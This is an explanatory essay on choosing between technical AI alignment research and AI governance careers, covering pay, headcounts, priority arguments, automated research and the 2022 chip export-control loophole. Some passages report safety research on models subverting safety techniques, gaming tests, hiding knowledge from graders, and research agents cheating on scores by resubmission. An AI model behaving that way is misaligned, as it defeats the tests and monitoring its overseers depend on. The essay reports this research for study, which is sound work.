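# Choosing between technical alignment research and AI governance or policy careers

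## What do people in technical alignment research and in AI governance do?

Technical alignment research and AI governance are the two main lines of work for people who want to reduce the risks of advanced AI. Technical alignment researchers do research and engineering meant to make AI systems do what people intend and not cause serious harm. "Technical safety research" is a slightly broader term that also includes work such as protecting systems against misuse. AI governance is work on the laws, standards, agreements and company rules that shape how people build and use AI, including research on what those rules should be. AI policy work is the part of governance done in or close to government, such as drafting bills, advising officials and carrying out rules.

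People in both fields work on the same dangers. Suppose a company's model behaves well in tests but badly once customers have it. A technical researcher looks for a way to detect the difference or remove it through training. Someone in governance works on who must run the tests, who may see the results, and what happens to the release if the model fails.

People have to choose between the two fields because the training diverges early and few can do both kinds at once. Leading technical research usually requires a doctorate and years of programming and experiments. Someone who wants to write AI law for a Senate committee needs to know how bills pass and to have the trust of people in Washington, and gains most of this on the job. The choice is hardest for people with machine-learning skills, because employers in both fields want them.

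Most of the published advice comes from a fairly small set of people and organisations. 80,000 Hours is a nonprofit that gives free career advice. Its largest donor has been Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy, which is also the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety work. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that places fellows in government, runs Emerging Tech Policy Careers, a free website on American policy jobs. TechCongress is a nonprofit that places people with technical backgrounds in congressional offices. Richard Ngo has worked on safety at Google DeepMind and on governance at OpenAI, and draws on both in his advice. Lennart Heim moved from computer engineering into compute governance, which means governing AI through the specialised chips and data centres needed to train and run it. Much of the argument over this choice has taken place on the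 Effective Altruism Forum, the message board of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with money and careers. These sources offer mostly judgement based on experience, and 80,000 Hours says that its reviews of technical research and of US government work each rest on a "medium-depth investigation".

### Technical alignment research

80,000 Hours' *AI safety technical research* first divides the work into empirical and theoretical research, with most projects falling somewhere between the two. Empirical researchers run experiments on existing models. Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science*, a job advert from early 2026, lists a sample project of training language models to subvert the company's own safety techniques and measuring how well they succeed. This can reveal weaknesses in a safeguard before they matter. *Research Engineer/Research Scientist*,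 a mid-2026 advert from the UK government's AI Security Institute, gives the example of building a benchmark of how far overseers can rely on a model's written reasoning to monitor it, and comparing models from several companies.

Theoretical researchers use mathematics and careful argument to study systems that may not exist yet. They look for a property that a safe system ought to have, then for an algorithm with that property or a way to check for it. One well-known problem on 80,000 Hours' list is eliciting latent knowledge, set out by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu. In their example, an AI system guards a diamond, and a thief has tampered with the camera so that the picture still looks fine after the diamond is gone. The system has information showing that the diamond is gone, and the problem is how to train it to report this when the people grading its answers can see only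 the picture. Researchers typically propose a training method, then look for a case in which it would reward a reassuring but false answer. There are far fewer jobs of this kind, and 80,000 Hours thinks that most of the junior ones are in universities.

The other division is between research leads, who propose projects, manage a team and set its direction, and contributors, who carry out the research. A lead might spend a week deciding whether a planned experiment could change anyone's mind about a safeguard, while a contributor might spend that week getting the experiment to run. The AI Security Institute divides the work a little differently. Its research scientists design experiments and write up the results, while its research engineers build the tools that let the experiments run quickly and at scale. It expects both to direct AI agents and check the quality of their work, so the "lots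 of programming" that 80,000 Hours describes now includes a good deal of supervising agents.

Researchers disagree sharply about which approaches can work, and 80,000 Hours warns newcomers that whatever they work on, someone in the field will probably think it useless.

### AI governance

Governance researchers work at think tanks, universities and nonprofits such as the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). A typical task is to work out when a company should be liable for harm its AI system causes, then turn the answer into a recommendation legislators can use. Topics at GovAI range from risk management to the economics and geopolitics of AI. Some former holders of its *Visiting Position* have gone on secondment to governments, and one launched an organisation for international dialogues on AI governance.

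Other people do governance work inside AI companies. Anthropic's advert for a *Technical Policy Lead, Government & Third-Party Safety Partnerships*, which closed in January 2026, describes a job centred on outside testing of the company's models. The person decides which requests from outside organisations to take up, helps the lawyers negotiate agreements with government institutes, arranges technical access for the testers, and makes sure the results reach the teams that can act on them. The job involves very little research and is closer to diplomacy, but it requires someone who can follow the technical arguments.

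The fullest published guidance on government jobs concerns the United States. 80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government* argues that carrying out a policy well is often a bigger bottleneck than thinking of one. In Congress, committee staff write much of the legislation, while a member's personal staff cover many subjects, which may include AI. Agency staff turn laws and orders into enforceable rules. The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, specifies which chips need export controls and where they may go, and a badly written definition can undo the policy. White House offices advise the president and coordinate the agencies. *The US AI policy landscape*, also from 80,000 Hours, says that an intern in Congress will probably spend much of the day answering phones. But decision makers often defer to their staff, so even fairly junior people can have real influence.

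Technical governance, where the two fields overlap, is technical work done mainly to help governance succeed. The most common form is model evaluation, which tests what an AI model can do or how it behaves in order to judge its risks. Another is finding ways to verify how a data centre is using its chips. Without them, a treaty limiting large training runs would be hard to enforce. The daily work can look just like empirical alignment research. At the AI Security Institute, the same team that studies whether models can recognise and game a test may also review a company's safety case before the company deploys a system. A safety case is a structured argument that the system is safe enough to release.

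### Pay and working conditions

80,000 Hours' technical review gives a median salary of $222,000 for software engineers in the San Francisco Bay Area, but that figure dates from 2020. Recent adverts and pay scales are a better guide, though the sample of adverts is small and Anthropic's figures exclude equity. Besides the adverts already described, the table draws on Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science, London* (2026), GovAI's *Research Scholar* (2026) and the University of Oxford's *Postdoctoral Researcher in AI & Risk (Oxford AI Governance Initiative)* (2026). For American civil servants, it uses the Office of Personnel Management's *Salary Table 2026-DCB* (2026), the official pay scale for Washington.

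| Work | Employer and place | Annual pay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Technical research, company | Anthropic, San Francisco | $350,000–500,000 |
| Technical research, company | Anthropic, London | £250,000–270,000 |
| Technical research, government | AI Security Institute, London | £65,000–145,000, by level |
| Governance, company | Anthropic, San Francisco, Washington or London | $230,000–265,000 |
| Governance research, nonprofit | GovAI | £75,000–103,500 |
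| Governance research, university | University of Oxford | £49,119–58,265 |
| Federal civil service | OPM scale, Washington | $70,623 (grade 9, first step) to $197,200 (cap) |

Technical work pays more than policy work within a single company. At Anthropic, the alignment salary range starts $85,000 above the top of the policy range. The kind of employer seems to matter even more than the field. The AI Security Institute expects to fill its advertised post at £85,000 to £95,000, which is roughly a third of what Anthropic offers alignment researchers in the same city and well within GovAI's range for governance research. About half of the institute's figure is a special allowance for technical staff, added to a base salary of £44,195, so non-technical colleagues at that level presumably earn a good deal less. In Washington, the federal pay cap is below the bottom of the range for Anthropic's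 policy job.

Location limits the options in both fields. Technical jobs cluster in the Bay Area and London, with some in university cities such as Oxford, New York, Pittsburgh and Boston. Anthropic wants staff in the office at least a quarter of the time, and the AI Security Institute wants them in three days a week. US federal policy jobs are mostly in-person jobs in Washington, DC. State governments are an alternative, and 80,000 Hours highlights California, New York, Texas, Florida and Washington state.

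Citizenship matters much more in governance than in technical research. Anthropic sponsors visas for many roles. Most US federal jobs require citizenship, though some congressional jobs are open to permanent residents and many think tanks hire foreigners. According to its careers page, *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*, the AI Security Institute can hire people of almost any nationality for technical roles, but non-technical staff must meet civil service nationality rules, for instance through Commonwealth citizenship or EU settled status.

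Some government posts also require a security clearance, which involves a background investigation. In the United States this can take from months to more than a year, and current illegal drug use, including marijuana use in states that have legalised it, generally disqualifies an applicant. In Britain, the AI Security Institute says that the lower levels of vetting usually require at least two years of recent residence in the country and the highest usually ten or more. This affects technical researchers too, since the institute strongly prefers those who are eligible for a counter-terrorist check.

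Governance researchers tend to work on short contracts. GovAI's visiting scholars stay a year, its *Research Fellow* post lasts two years and can be renewed, and the Oxford post is also fixed-term. In the US government, political appointees usually leave with the administration that appointed them, while career civil servants stay on. Still, 80,000 Hours lists long hours, low job security and high turnover among the drawbacks of government work as a whole. Technical jobs are hard to get, but 80,000 Hours notes that people who get one have plenty of other job options.

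Party politics affects government careers in ways that technical researchers seldom encounter. Jobs in Congress are nearly always partisan, and people rarely switch sides later. Even a past donation can mark someone as belonging to one party for many roles, and shut them out of political appointments while the other party holds the White House. Career civil servants are nonpartisan, but they have to carry out the policies of whoever wins.

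### How many people do each kind of work

The most cited headcounts are Stephen McAleese's, which are in full-time equivalents, so two half-time workers count as one. In 2022 he estimated about 300 in technical safety research and 100 in non-technical work, which covers policy, governance and advocacy. In his *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), he raises these estimates to about 600 and 500.

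He listed organisations and estimated the number of relevant staff at each from its team page, LinkedIn and its published work. He calls the final number for each an "intuitive guess". The 2025 lists contain 67 active technical organisations, with a total of 604 full-time equivalents, and 49 non-technical ones, with 500.

The apparent fivefold growth of governance may be overstated. McAleese's fitted trend for the non-technical field is about 30% a year, which would have turned 100 people into roughly 220 by 2025. Much of the remaining rise must come from a longer list or looser counting. For example, the "conservative estimate" for the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which has broad research interests, was five people in the discussion under his earlier post, *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*. In 2025 he counts 25 there.

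Commenters complain that McAleese counts too few people in the technical field. One noticed that he always revises past years' figures upward, which suggests he initially missed people, and inferred that the current figure might need to rise by 50 to 100%. Others were surprised that he counted only 40 people at Anthropic and 30 at Google DeepMind. McAleese conceded that he could be missing many employees who work on safety part of the time.

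There seems to be no comparable count for 2026. The closest is a Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (Olson, 2026), which roughly estimates that the companies' safety staff might fit on one transatlantic flight. Olson meant that as an alarmingly low number, but a full airliner would hold more people than McAleese lists at all the companies combined.

McAleese's list also omits researchers who do safety work without the label. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a study of what AI conferences publish, found 34 safety papers in 2020 and 1,282 in 2025, a rise from 0.5% to 6.4% of all accepted papers. The 2025 total is about two papers for every technical person on McAleese's list, many of whom do not write for conferences. Papers have several authors and the study may define safety more broadly than he does, but that output still seems too large for a field of 600.

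Any comparison between the two totals also depends on which field technical governance is counted in. McAleese counts 100 people as technical who work at the evaluation organisations METR and Apollo Research or at the AI Security Institute, which accounts for 50 of them. Some of their work is alignment research by any definition, but if all 100 were counted under governance instead, governance would be the larger field, by about 600 people to 500.

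## Which kind of work does more to reduce the risks of AI?

Nobody has measured how much a year of technical research or a year of governance work lowers the risks of AI, so people compare the two by argument. Most of the arguments are about importance, tractability and neglectedness. Importance is how much good solving a problem would do, tractability is how much progress extra work is likely to make, and neglectedness is how few people or resources the problem gets compared with its importance.

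### Levin's argument and his change of mind

In 2022 Trevor Levin, an organiser in the effective altruism movement, argued on the Effective Altruism Forum that most people in the movement who were early in their careers should try technical safety research for at least a few months. (He later softened "most" to "the plurality".)

He argued that people cannot tell whether they would be very good at a kind of work until they try it. Someone who is good at policy or philosophy is probably a good thinker in general, and so has some chance of being good at technical research. He also argued that careers differ enormously in how much good they do. If technical research is more than ten times as valuable as policy work, adding 0.01% to the world's technical research does more good than adding 0.1% to its policy work. He concluded that people should start with the work that would do the most good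 if they excelled at it, and move down the list only when they have good evidence that it does not suit them.

His last premise was that technical research ranked first on that list. By his count, only 100 to 200 people did it full-time, and he thought other work on AI would help only if technical researchers eventually solved the problem.

That premise is the weakest part of the argument, because technical solutions depend on governance too. A method for making AI safe does little good if companies don't use it. Suppose a good outcome needs both a technical solution, which has a 20% chance, and rules that get companies to adopt it, which have a 50% chance. The chance of both is 10%. Raising the technical chance by ten percentage points would add five points to the total, while raising the governance chance by ten would add only two. If the starting figures were reversed, governance would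 be the better choice. So even if policy depends on research, that doesn't show that research should come first. The choice depends on which is in the worse state and how hard each is to improve.

Levin took two objections seriously. Some alignment researchers believed that only a handful of geniuses could make progress, in which case even someone in the top 1% would contribute almost nothing. Levin thought they were likely enough to be wrong that trying alignment research was still worthwhile. A commenter, Locke_USA, pointed out that AI policy research was also extremely neglected, and that someone heading for a policy job might be worse off for spending months teaching themselves machine learning. Levin toned down his claims about policy careers in response.

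In May 2023 Levin went further and added a note withdrawing his conclusion. He now thought that most early-career people in the movement should try to contribute to governance, except those with exceptional talent for alignment research or a very strong fit for something else. He still stood by much of his reasoning, including the advice to start with the most important work, but he had come to see governance as more tractable than he had thought and alignment research as less so. He doesn't explain in the note why either estimate changed, though the political interest in AI that followed ChatGPT's release in November 2022 probably contributed. The method is very sensitive to guesses about tractability, and Levin's guesses changed enough within about a year to reverse his advice.

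### Why 80,000 Hours put governance first

80,000 Hours made a similar change in August 2024. *Updates to our research about AI risk and careers* ranked AI governance and policy first among the organisation's recommended career paths and moved technical safety research down to second. The organisation gave nine reasons for the change.

Several arguments for governance work concern its importance. Good governance could reduce dangers besides misalignment, such as catastrophic misuse and stable totalitarianism, and 80,000 Hours thought it plausible, though highly uncertain, that these make up most of the possible bad outcomes. Governance would probably also be needed to ensure that companies consistently used any technical breakthrough. It could give technical researchers more time, and people in governance jobs inside AI companies could affect how the technology develops. These arguments have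 held up best because they depend little on what any particular government does, but they are not decisive. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, told the podcast host Zershaaneh Qureshi in May 2026 that AI now raises a much wider range of problems than alignment, but that misalignment and loss of control are probably still the most important and neglected.

On tractability, 80,000 Hours argued in an update that governments were readier to act than a few years earlier, governance jobs were multiplying, and experts were increasingly excited about technical governance. Events since then have been mixed. 80,000 Hours had listed President Biden's executive order on AI as a sign of progress, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California's legislature had just passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic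 harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill the next month.

Narrower state laws on frontier AI have passed, but they mostly make companies disclose what they are doing. California's SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December and amended in 2026, is broadly similar. These laws may not last. 80,000 Hours says that states move much faster than the federal government but warns that federal action could override state laws, and in December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

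80,000 Hours also argued that governance was more neglected, because the field was less developed and industry's efforts to block risk-reducing policy might mean that more advocates were needed. By McAleese's counts, governance has since nearly caught up with technical research in size, which weakens the first point. Industry opposition has grown. In August 2025, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the backers of Leading the Future, a political fund that started with more than $100 million to oppose candidates who favour strict AI rules. Such well-funded opposition makes an extra advocate more useful but also less likely to win.

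One of the nine reasons deserves less weight than the others. 80,000 Hours noted that many people with technical talent were choosing governance because they thought they could do more good there. Their choice is some evidence, because they know both fields, but some of them had presumably been reading 80,000 Hours, so their views may not be independent of its own.

The organisation never claimed that the gap was large, and said in the same update that technical research would easily be many people's best option. It gives the same verdict in its reviews of technical research and of US government work: for someone well suited to the career, it "may be the best way for you to have a social impact".

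### Buying time

Some people think the choice should depend on which work buys more time, which was only one item on 80,000 Hours' list. In November 2022, Akash Wasil, Olivia Jimenez and Thomas Larsen published *Instead of technical research, more people should focus on buying time*. They wanted more alignment researchers to work on delaying dangerous AI, mainly by persuading the companies building it. Some of the work they proposed was technical, such as demonstrating a dangerous failure clearly enough to convince a company's engineers.

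Their main argument was that a delay gives everyone else in the field more time to work. With about 600 technical researchers, delaying dangerous AI by one week gives the field 600 extra weeks of research. That is more than ten years of work for one person, and few researchers could do that much in a week.

But few people could delay a worldwide industry by a week. Someone with a 1% chance of doing so would add six weeks of research on average, and someone with a 0.01% chance would add less than half a day. The calculation also assumes that the extra time is as good as ordinary research time. It could be better because researchers would have more advanced models to study, but it could be worse if only the most careful companies slow down and others take the lead, or if chips accumulate during the pause and progress jumps when it ends. Clumsy outreach might also make the companies' staff less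 receptive to safety arguments. The case for buying time is therefore much stronger for an agreement that binds all the leading developers, which would need governance work to negotiate it and technical governance work to verify compliance.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that had worked on the theory of alignment for most of its history, announced in January 2024 that it would put policy and communication ahead of research. Its leaders had reported in 2020 that their research programme had largely failed, and they now thought alignment research very unlikely to succeed in time. They wanted governments to agree to halt the development of AI smarter than humans. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, and Nate Soares, its president, argued publicly for a halt in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

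MIRI gave up its main line of work, which organisations rarely do, and its staff knew the technical problem well. But its experience is better evidence about mathematical theory than about the experiments on existing models that most technical researchers now do. Its leaders were also unusually pessimistic long before 2024.

### What automated research changes

Levin and MIRI were judging how much human researchers could achieve. AI agents now do some of this research, and they do it very well on one kind of problem.

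Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 ten familiar failures to fix in small open models. The failures included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users at the expense of the truth) and giving in to jailbreaks. Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on one chip, sent it to a separate evaluator and saw how its score compared with the others'. The score measured how much of the gap between the original model's result and a perfect one the method had closed. A method had to improve the model's results on every one of several benchmarks to score above zero, and the researchers rejected methods that damaged the model's general abilities.

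On all ten failures, the top-scoring method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Twenty-eight people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to devise a method. They submitted ideas for seven of the failures, and the best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that on deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the humans closed 20%. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the human researchers were paid $150 an hour.

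Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest was uneven. The humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the AI figure is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts and so is partly due to luck. In a comparison that is harder to dismiss, the researchers started 30 new runs from the humans' ideas and 30 from directions the agents chose themselves, and the human ideas made no difference. On problems like these, the agents don't seem to need an experienced person to tell them where to start.

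However, people had chosen the failures and the benchmarks. The agents also cheated in 2.4% of the 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method to get a higher score by chance. Monitoring caught this, but the agents weren't trying very hard to hide it.

The choice of what to research is much harder to score. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could tell which of two AI-written safety proposals experienced researchers preferred. Four researchers rated each group of proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test used 92 pairs of proposals on which the researchers felt confident and the scores differed clearly. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with them 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. Almost all the models were statistically close to guessing, including Claude Opus 5 and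 GPT-5.6-Sol, which were among the best on general tests of AI agents.

With so few pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about ten points either way, so the order of the models means little. The 77% figure measures how often researchers agree with one another, not how often they are right. Before discussion, and with unclear cases included, they agreed only 53% of the time. A commenter on the LessWrong post of *TASTE* objected that neither the humans nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

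Models have the same weakness in AI research more generally. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 AI-written proposals with what researchers in four areas later published, and found that the models did much worse than the researchers, especially at turning a promising direction into a concrete approach.

These results suggest that technical researchers who mainly test fixes against an existing benchmark will soon face a lot of cheap competition from AI. They are weaker evidence about people who find new failures, build the tests or decide which results to trust. frmsaul (2026), in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, expects automation of measurable tasks to free researchers for that work. People will still need to do it, because the worst errors may go unnoticed. Bowkis, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that automated research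 could produce a convincing but mistaken case that the next model is safe, even if the AI doing the research isn't trying to deceive anyone.

If AI advances quickly, slow preparation is a disadvantage in either field. Todd cited a forecast by Jack Clark of Anthropic that there is a 60% chance AI research and development will be automated by the end of 2028. Someone who starts a doctorate now would probably finish after that, and gaining influence in government also takes a long time.

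Policy work is exposed to automation too, though there is much less evidence about it. A model can already summarise a bill or draft a memo. The nearest test is probably *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), which tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, an organisation that researches AI trends. None met its standard for an employee. Epoch's work is more like a think tank's than a congressional office's, where much depends on whether officials trust the person advising them. That part of the job looks harder to automate, and it could keep people employed. Todd says that radiologists spend only about a third of their time analysing images, and that their numbers have grown even though AI reads images well. The same could be true of research leads, who spend much of their time managing people and making judgement calls.

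### How each kind of work can do harm

The main danger in technical research is speeding up AI before adequate safeguards exist. 80,000 Hours sees a real danger that most jobs at the leading AI companies do this, though it thinks safety research, security and some governance roles there are much more likely to help. Even safety research can speed up AI, as happened with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Safety researchers including Paul Christiano helped develop the method to make AI do what people want, and OpenAI later used it to make ChatGPT appealing to users. Safety researchers still disagree about whether the work was good on balance.

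80,000 Hours worries that people working in government might tie AI safety to one political camp, making it easier for the other to dismiss. They might also give the false impression that the risks are under control, or block very beneficial technology. A law can seem sensible when it passes and still miss the danger. Congress responded to the opioid epidemic with major laws in 2016 and 2018 that mostly dealt with prescriptions, but deaths kept rising through 2022 because illegally made fentanyl had become the main cause. An AI law that covers only today's risks could fail in the same way while voters believe the problem is solved.

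False reassurance is a risk in technical work too, since a weak evaluation can make a dangerous model look safe. Mistakes are hard to undo in both fields. 80,000 Hours points out that a harmful policy is much harder to reverse than a misguided think tank report. Nobody can withdraw a technique that speeds up AI once competitors know it, either. Technical researchers have more control over these risks, because they can turn down a project or keep a result private. A congressional staffer has to work with people who have other priorities, and negotiations may turn a careful bill into a bad one.

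## Should people with machine-learning skills work on governance?

The main reason for people with machine-learning skills to work on governance is that few people in governance have those skills. Many people who have them never consider governance. In *The case for taking your technical expertise to the field of AI*, 80,000 Hours admits that its enthusiasm for safety research sometimes gave technically trained readers the impression that research was their main option.

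### How scarce the skills are

*AI Governance Needs Technical Work* (2022), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued for technical work in governance to readers who thought they had to choose between technical alignment research and non-technical governance. Its examples include devices that record how much computing a chip does, equipment that finds hidden data centres by their heat, and security that stops rivals from stealing a model. One expert estimated that only about 8 to 15 full-time equivalents were doing such work with a focus on large-scale risks. An April 2023 update, in AI Safety Fundamentals' version of the post, raised the estimate to between 18 and 25, mostly because METR (then called ARC Evals) and Epoch AI had been hiring. Some specialities, such as hardware engineering, still had no more than five people.

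Those figures are now far too low. In *Day 2 Opening Remarks*, Heim (2025) told a conference on technical AI policy in Washington that 200 or 300 people had come, and that the field had been a niche when he started four or five years earlier. Attendance is not a reliable measure of the field's size, since some people come out of curiosity. But even if only half of the 100 people McAleese counted at evaluation bodies belong to the field, it has grown several times over. A newcomer today therefore adds a much smaller share to it than one did in 2022.

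Heim still thought there were too few people. In the talk, he divided his job, which he saw as different from ordinary AI policy, into three tasks. The first is understanding trends in AI. Heim's career in the field began when he found that the amount of computing used to train AI systems was doubling every six months. The second is using such findings to inform policy. For example, if data centres will need far more electricity, officials have to know where companies could build them and whether China can add power faster than the United States. The third is building technical mechanisms, such as a way to check that an exported chip is where the buyer said it would be. Heim particularly wanted engineers to work on verification, because outsiders currently have to trust AI companies mostly at their word about what they are doing, and countries are unlikely to agree on limits they can't check.

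Heim's evidence for the shortage was the reaction to DeepSeek, a Chinese company that reported training a strong model on only about 2,000 chips. Many people concluded that computing power no longer mattered and that American export controls had failed. Heim thought the result was fairly predictable and these conclusions were wrong, and he took the panic as a sign that there are "not that many adults in the room". He admitted he might be biased, since he works on compute. The episode suggests that the debate in Washington was badly informed, but it doesn't show how many more experts would have been needed to improve it.

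### How Nvidia got around the 2022 chip rule

The export controls themselves are a better example of what technical advice can do. In October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. A chip needed a licence if it could exchange at least 600 gigabytes of data per second with other chips, counting both directions and excluding memory, and had a processing score of at least 4,800. The score is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, so a chip that does 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second scores exactly 4,800.

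Nvidia's datasheet for the A100, one of the leading AI chips of the time, lists 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second and links at 600 gigabytes per second. The A100 therefore needed a licence, so Nvidia offered its Chinese customers the A800 instead. Lenovo Press, Lenovo's publisher of technical server guides, lists the A800 with the same number of operations per second. Nvidia had slowed only the links, to 400 gigabytes per second.

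| | Processing score | Link speed (gigabytes per second) | Licence needed for China? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Threshold in the rule | 4,800 | 600 | Only if a chip reaches both |
| A100 | 312 × 16 = 4,992 | 600 | Yes |
| A800 | 312 × 16 = 4,992 | 400 | No |

Even looking up the specifications takes care. Nvidia's datasheet for the workstation version of the A800 gives a peak of 623.8 trillion operations per second, apparently on the assumption that the chip can skip half the calculations when enough of the numbers are zero. The rule excludes that shortcut, so the relevant figure is half that.

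According to Reuters' *Nvidia offers new advanced chip for China that meets U.S. export controls*, the A800 went into production in the third quarter of 2022, which was around the time of the rule or even before it. Nvidia had some warning, since it had disclosed in August that the government was requiring a licence for the A100.

A technical adviser could have found the gap in the draft with simple arithmetic. Since a chip had to meet both conditions, one with links at 599 gigabytes per second would have been exempt however fast it calculated. The adviser could then have asked how much a buyer would lose by using slower links. Moving the same data takes 50% longer at 400 gigabytes per second than at 600. If a training run spends a tenth of its time on these transfers, the whole run takes only 5% longer, and if it spends 40%, the run takes 20% longer. Engineers can often avoid part of this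 delay by moving data while the chips are calculating.

Even without the link condition, Nvidia could have got under the 4,800 threshold by cutting the A100's processing speed by about 4%. So the adviser would also have had to warn that the threshold was too close to the chip it was meant to cover, and that a single cut-off gives companies a reason to design products just below it.

The Bureau of Industry and Security dealt with both problems a year later. Its *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023) announced that link speed would no longer count. A chip now needed a licence if it exceeded either the old processing threshold or a new one for performance density (roughly, processing power per unit of chip area). Exporters also had to notify the government before selling certain chips just below the limits. Outside experts had helped with the changes.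 The bureau cited public comments among its reasons, and in WTTL's *Thea Kendler Discusses the Oct 17th Rules*, Commerce Department official Thea Kendler thanks a technical advisory committee for a more precise measure of processing performance.

Meanwhile, Chinese companies had been able to buy powerful chips legally for another year. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) reports that DeepSeek says it trained its V3 model on H800s, which Nvidia had also designed to comply with the 2022 rule. Heim and Huang, in *DeepSeek What the Headlines Miss*, argue that real restrictions on AI chips only began in October 2023, so it was too early to call them a failure.

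This doesn't prove that the bureau lacked engineers in 2022. It also wanted to restrict supercomputers, which depend on fast links between chips, and officials may have known about the gap and accepted it to limit the damage to trade. But similar problems keep coming up. 80,000 Hours' *Technical governance* notes that in January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369–22 to stop Chinese companies from getting around the controls by using restricted chips through the cloud. Members of Congress evidently agree on the goal, but somebody still has to work out how cloud providers can identify their customers and how much computing is too much.

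### Laws that assume missing technology

Unlike export controls, which depend on things that a laboratory can measure, many AI rules depend on methods that do not exist yet. *Technical Research and Talent is Needed for Effective AI Governance* (Reuel, Soder et al., 2024) shows this by comparing the state of research with the European Union's AI Act, President Biden's executive order on AI, the White House's non-binding Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, and two Chinese regulations, on recommendation algorithms and on AI-generated media.

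They found gaps in every area they examined. Governments wanted AI systems to protect personal data, but nobody had a robust way to stop a language model from revealing private information when an attacker prompted it skilfully. The EU requires developers to report general-purpose models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, which it presumes pose systemic risk, but regulators had no way to verify whether someone was training one. The EU and the United States required developers to test for dangerous capabilities, but many risks had no test, and researchers weren't sure how far to trust the tests they had. Chinese rules required companies to keep certain content out of their systems' output, but users could still get around the safeguards.

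In the paper, technical researchers argue for more technical research, and they chose the documents used as examples. Still, the gaps are easy to check against the wording of the laws. Biden's order is no longer in force, but the EU's threshold still applies. A year after co-writing the paper, Bucknall (2025), in *An Overview of Technical AI Governance*, gave watermarking, which means hiding a detectable mark in AI-generated content, as a case of policymakers promoting an uncertain solution. Heim said in the same month that verification was still missing too. For people looking for a project, *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, a research agenda, lists many unsolved problems by type.

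Reuel and colleagues also want more technical people inside government. They compare AI with the Boeing 737 MAX, whose flight-control software contributed to two fatal crashes. Engineers at the American aviation regulator had not fully understood the software, and the regulator let it through as low-risk without thorough scrutiny. As evidence of a shortage, the paper cites a 2017 source which found that fewer than 1% of new AI PhDs in the United States went into government and more than 65% into the private sector. These figures are old, and they show where graduates went, not how many jobs the government had for them.

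### Demand in 2026

In its more up-to-date review of technical governance, 80,000 Hours writes that there are "far more roles open than people qualified to fill them", but it gives no count of vacancies or applicants. Its evidence is largely what experts told it. One of those experts, Heim, commented on drafts of the review and had also given feedback on *AI Governance Needs Technical Work*, so the three sources are not fully independent.

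The most concrete new demand is for auditors. Illinois passed the first state law requiring large AI developers to have independent audits every year, starting in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* by the law firm Morrison Foerster (July 2026). Reuel and colleagues found in 2024 that few organisations could do such work. Some AI companies have also voluntarily started to give outside evaluators access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR employees now have access similar to that of its own staff. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These jobs are important but very scarce, and they suit people who could also do alignment research.

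Many policy jobs require much less. 80,000 Hours reports that a bachelor's degree in computer science or a master's in machine learning is often highly valued in Washington, and that explaining a concept clearly can matter more than research ability. *Techies Wanted*, another post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a second-hand but believable account of an influential policymaker who hadn't known that adapting an existing model takes a small fraction of the computing needed to train it. Learning this apparently persuaded the policymaker to support restrictions on releasing some models openly.

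If a bachelor's degree is enough to do a job well, that is encouraging for people with ordinary technical qualifications. But a leading researcher who takes such a job adds less than you would expect from their CV, and would probably do more good designing evaluations or verification methods. AI may also make basic technical knowledge less scarce. An official can now ask a model to look for loopholes in a draft rule, though someone still has to think of asking and be able to judge the answer.

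### Getting into government

80,000 Hours considers fellowships among the best ways into policy for technical people, and Reuel and colleagues name TechCongress and the Horizon Fellowship as examples. TechCongress fellows usually spend about a year in Congress, while Horizon fellows may instead go to federal agencies or think tanks. Both programmes pay their fellows, so an office can get an expert it couldn't afford to hire.

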